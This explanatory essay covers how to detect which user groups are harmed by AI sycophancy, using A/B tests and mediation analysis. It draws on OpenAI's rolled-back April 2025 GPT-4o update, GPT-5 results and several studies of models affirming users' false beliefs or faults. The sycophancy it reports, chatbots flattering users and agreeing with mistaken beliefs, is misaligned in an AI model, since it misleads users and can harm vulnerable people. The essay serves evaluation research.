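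OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

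Offline tests mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and chose to launch. It completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

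The A/B tests had measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. According to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users in the tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. An update can therefore score well on average approval and usage even though its developer withdraws it within days.

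The case doesn't show which users the update harmed, because OpenAI published no estimate of its effect on any group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. But there is no comparison group for these people, and their crises weren't limited to the few days when the updated version was the default.

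The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing the April update with the March one would miss any harm the March version had already done. A mediation analysis of the March update could have estimated how much of its benefit would remain without the added sycophancy.

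OpenAI could have learned more from its emergency change to the system prompt by giving the new instructions to a random half of users for a day. It could then have compared two groups using the same model with different levels of sycophancy.

### What an A/B test would have to record

To find groups harmed through sycophancy, a developer needs user characteristics recorded before the test, sycophancy scores for the conversations, and a measure of some outcome other than user approval. OpenAI had some of these by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

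| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test with real users | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophancy scored in the test | No | Yes |
| Published results by group | None | Free and paid users |
| Published effect on users' beliefs, decisions or wellbeing | None | None |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model reduced the prevalence of sycophancy by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. These figures show how the mediator changed in each group, but not which group's rate fell by more percentage points. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.1% for free users and from 6% to 1.5% for paid users, free users would have had the larger drop. The figures also come from a random sample of replies, so heavy users of ChatGPT count for more than occasional users.

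The outcome is harder to obtain. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The company still treats whether people return as a sign of usefulness, but the April update had done well on that measure too. A developer could ask users who state a false belief a related question a few days later, and could record whether programmers' code eventually passes its tests.

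Large services have enough users to study small groups. Detecting a loss like group B's takes about 2,440 group members per model, so if the group makes up 1% of users, an A/B test needs 244,000 users per model. The total for both models is about 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported. But if only 5% of people answer the follow-up question, the test needs 4.9 million users per model. The result could also be biased if the model affects who answers.

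Detecting rare harms requires even larger tests. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If an update raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, another 56,000 people would show possible signs, but a test would need about 2.35 million users per model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI's estimate describes users at one time, so it doesn't show whether any model caused these signs.

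### Mediation analyses of A/B tests outside AI

*The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (Yin and Hong, 2019) applies mediation analysis to a test of a new recommendation panel on Etsy, an online marketplace. The panel raised clicks on recommendations by 28.3% and lowered clicks on ordinary search results by 1.4%. Yin and Hong used two linear regressions, one for search clicks (the mediator) and one for sales, to split the panel's effect on sales into the part that came through search clicks and the part that did not.

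| Change from the old version | Conversion rate (visits leading to a purchase) | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +0.50% | +0.17% (not significant) |
| Indirect effect, through search clicks | −0.28% | −0.42% |
| Total effect | +0.22% (not significant) | −0.25% (not significant) |

The panel appeared to raise the conversion rate, but an apparent loss through search partly hid the gain. Etsy launched the panel and decided to improve its search results next. A developer might similarly keep a fine-tuned model and train away its sycophancy.

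But the split depends on a strong assumption. People who arrive intending to buy probably search more and buy more, which would make search clicks look more valuable than they are. If this intention accounted for half of the association, the indirect effect on the conversion rate would be about −0.14% and the direct effect +0.36%. Yin and Hong couldn't adjust for users' age, gender or education, because Etsy allows purchases without an account and privacy protections make such data hard to obtain. They also didn't estimate effects for separate groups.

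Yin and Hong's method does not generally work when unrecorded behaviour elsewhere on the site affects both searching and buying, though they argue that it does. Suppose the panel leads people to browse gift pages, browsing makes them search more and buy more, and searching has no effect on buying. The indirect effect through search is then zero, but people who search more still buy more, so the regression estimate is not zero. Yin and Hong acknowledge that such behaviour makes the errors in their two equations correlated. In the sensitivity analysis by Imai and colleagues, this correlation is ρ, and the estimate is biased when ρ is not zero.

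*Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com* (Öztan, van Havre and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated data to show why it helps to record groups beforehand. In the simulation, a change to a travel site raises bookings by business travellers from one to three per visitor and leaves other visitors' bookings unchanged. Business travellers cancel 14% of their bookings and others cancel 7%, with or without the change, so the change affects cancellations only through the number of bookings.

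Because business travellers now make a larger share of the bookings, the overall cancellation rate rises from 9.8% to 11.7%. A regression that adjusts for the number of bookings but not for traveller type gives a false direct effect of 65 extra cancellations a day. When Öztan and colleagues included traveller type, the estimated direct effects were close to zero and not significant. Leaving out difficulty caused the same kind of error in the example with easy and hard prompts.

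New software makes these calculations easier. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a framework that lets an analyst who has estimated a total effect choose a mediator and reuse the features recorded before the test. The analyst still has to assume sequential ignorability.

### Conversations with several replies

The analysis so far treats sycophancy as a property of a single reply. In a conversation, each reply influences the user's next message, which influences the next reply. The user's message is a post-treatment confounder, because earlier replies change it and it affects both later sycophancy and the outcome.

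Suppose users in group B, who state a false belief, get two replies from the model in each conversation. As before, the first reply is sycophantic 20% of the time with the old model and 60% with the new one. The user then either insists on the belief or doesn't.

| | User insists | User doesn't insist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users after a sycophantic first reply | 80% | 20% |
| Share of users after any other first reply | 30% | 70% |
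| Sycophantic second replies, old model | 20% | 5% |
| Sycophantic second replies, new model | 50% | 10% |
| Right answers after a non-sycophantic second reply, new model | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers after a sycophantic second reply, new model | 20% | 60% |

With the new model, 49.2% of users end up right. That share would be 61.8% if both replies were sycophantic only as often as the old model's in the same situation, so the increase in sycophancy lowers it by 12.6 percentage points. Restoring the old rate of sycophancy in the first reply alone would recover 9.6 of those points.

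An ordinary regression can't find this. If it adjusts for whether the user insists, the first reply appears harmless, because that reply does harm only by making users insist. If it doesn't adjust, the second reply appears to do 31 to 40 points of harm instead of 20, because users who insist get more sycophancy and are also more often wrong.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they measure a mediator at several visits. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) describes interventional effects that set the mediator at each visit by a random draw, given the history so far. The 61.8% above comes from the same kind of calculation, with replies in place of visits. *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (2022) develops a more general approach for when all three change over time. A developer would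 still have to assume that the recorded conversation captures everything that affects both a reply and what follows it.

Conversations also end at different times. A user who leaves after being corrected has no later replies to score, so if sycophancy keeps people talking, the average score over all replies will depend partly on who stayed. *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators* (Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues, 2019) deals with a similar problem in data from the LEADER trial, where some patients died before the mediator was next measured.

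Replaying old conversations through the new model misses some of the change. In the example, when the new model answers second messages that users wrote to the old one, sycophancy in the second reply rises from 11% to 26%. In live use it would rise to 34%, because the new model's first replies make more users insist.

Memory can carry these effects into later conversations. OpenAI says that user memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. If a chatbot saves a user's false belief as a fact about them, a different model may read it later. Developers should therefore assign each user one model for the whole test, rather than assigning a model to each conversation. They can define groups using memories saved before the test, but not during it.

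### Which user features might matter

Personal context often makes models more sycophantic, but the effect varies greatly between models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They asked five models about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator in the wrong. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 points more likely to find no fault with the user, Claude Sonnet 4 33 points and GPT-4.1 Mini 16 points. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

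Neither gender nor political views significantly changed the effect of context. But dividing the 38 students by both leaves only 6 to 13 people in each group, so the study could have missed large differences. Jain and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found less agreement with male advice-seekers. Klem and Peters cite a study by Maltbie and Raval that found particularly high sycophancy toward Hispanic personas. These results may be compatible, since a model may respond differently to a gender or ethnicity stated in the prompt than to one it could infer from weeks of conversation.

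Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with synthetic users. When a profile matching the user came directly before the query, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When a long conversation about mathematics and science separated the matching profile from the query, the effect fell to 3.87 points.

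In their data, the users who receive the most sycophancy also aren't necessarily those for whom a change increases it the most. The table gives rates of inappropriate agreement without personal context and after a long conversation that matched the user's persona.

| User's apparent openness to disagreement | No personal context | After a matching conversation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
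| Low | 34.2% | 34.3% | +0.1 |
| Medium | 16.6% | 18.8% | +2.2 |
| High | 14.0% | 16.8% | +2.8 |

A developer who studied only the least open users because they have the highest rates would see almost no effect from the conversation. These figures measure how personal context affects results in a benchmark, not how fine-tuning affects real users. To find out whether fine-tuning adds more sycophancy for people with saved profiles, a developer would need to test both the original and fine-tuned models with and without the profiles.

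Sycophancy rates also vary with how the model is accessed. Klem and Peters averaged their results over four kinds of social sycophancy and found a rate for ChatGPT of 81.6% on the public website and 63.6% through the programming interface. The website rate was also higher for Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%), but lower for DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%).

Such a gap doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between an old and a new model. If the website adds 18 points to both, testing through the programming interface still measures the change between them correctly. But the gap varied significantly between models, so a developer can't assume it will stay the same after fine-tuning. The study started a new conversation for each prompt, so it doesn't show how the gap changes over a long conversation.

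### Defining groups without profiling users

The features most likely to reveal harm may be ones that users haven't chosen to share, but models can often infer them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their political views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, although the conversations were mostly about everyday tasks. A developer could use the same technique to label users by politics, health or emotional state. Those labels could help protect vulnerable people, but they could also leak or help the company exploit those people.

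Inferred labels also identify rare groups poorly. Suppose a classifier looks for a condition that affects 0.07% of users and is right 99% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. About 6.5% of the users it flags will have the condition. If an update lowered the share of right answers by 10 percentage points among people with the condition and affected no one else, the share in the flagged group would fall by only about 0.65 points.

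Developers can avoid much of this by starting with features of the prompt, such as its topic or whether it contains a false claim. In the worked example, these features are enough to find group B. For traits such as age or a health condition, developers can ask volunteers before the test, explain the purpose and publish only group averages. The volunteers may differ from other users, but random assignment still gives a valid comparison of the two models among them. A prompt-based search may miss harm to vulnerable users, because their messages may look like everyone else's.
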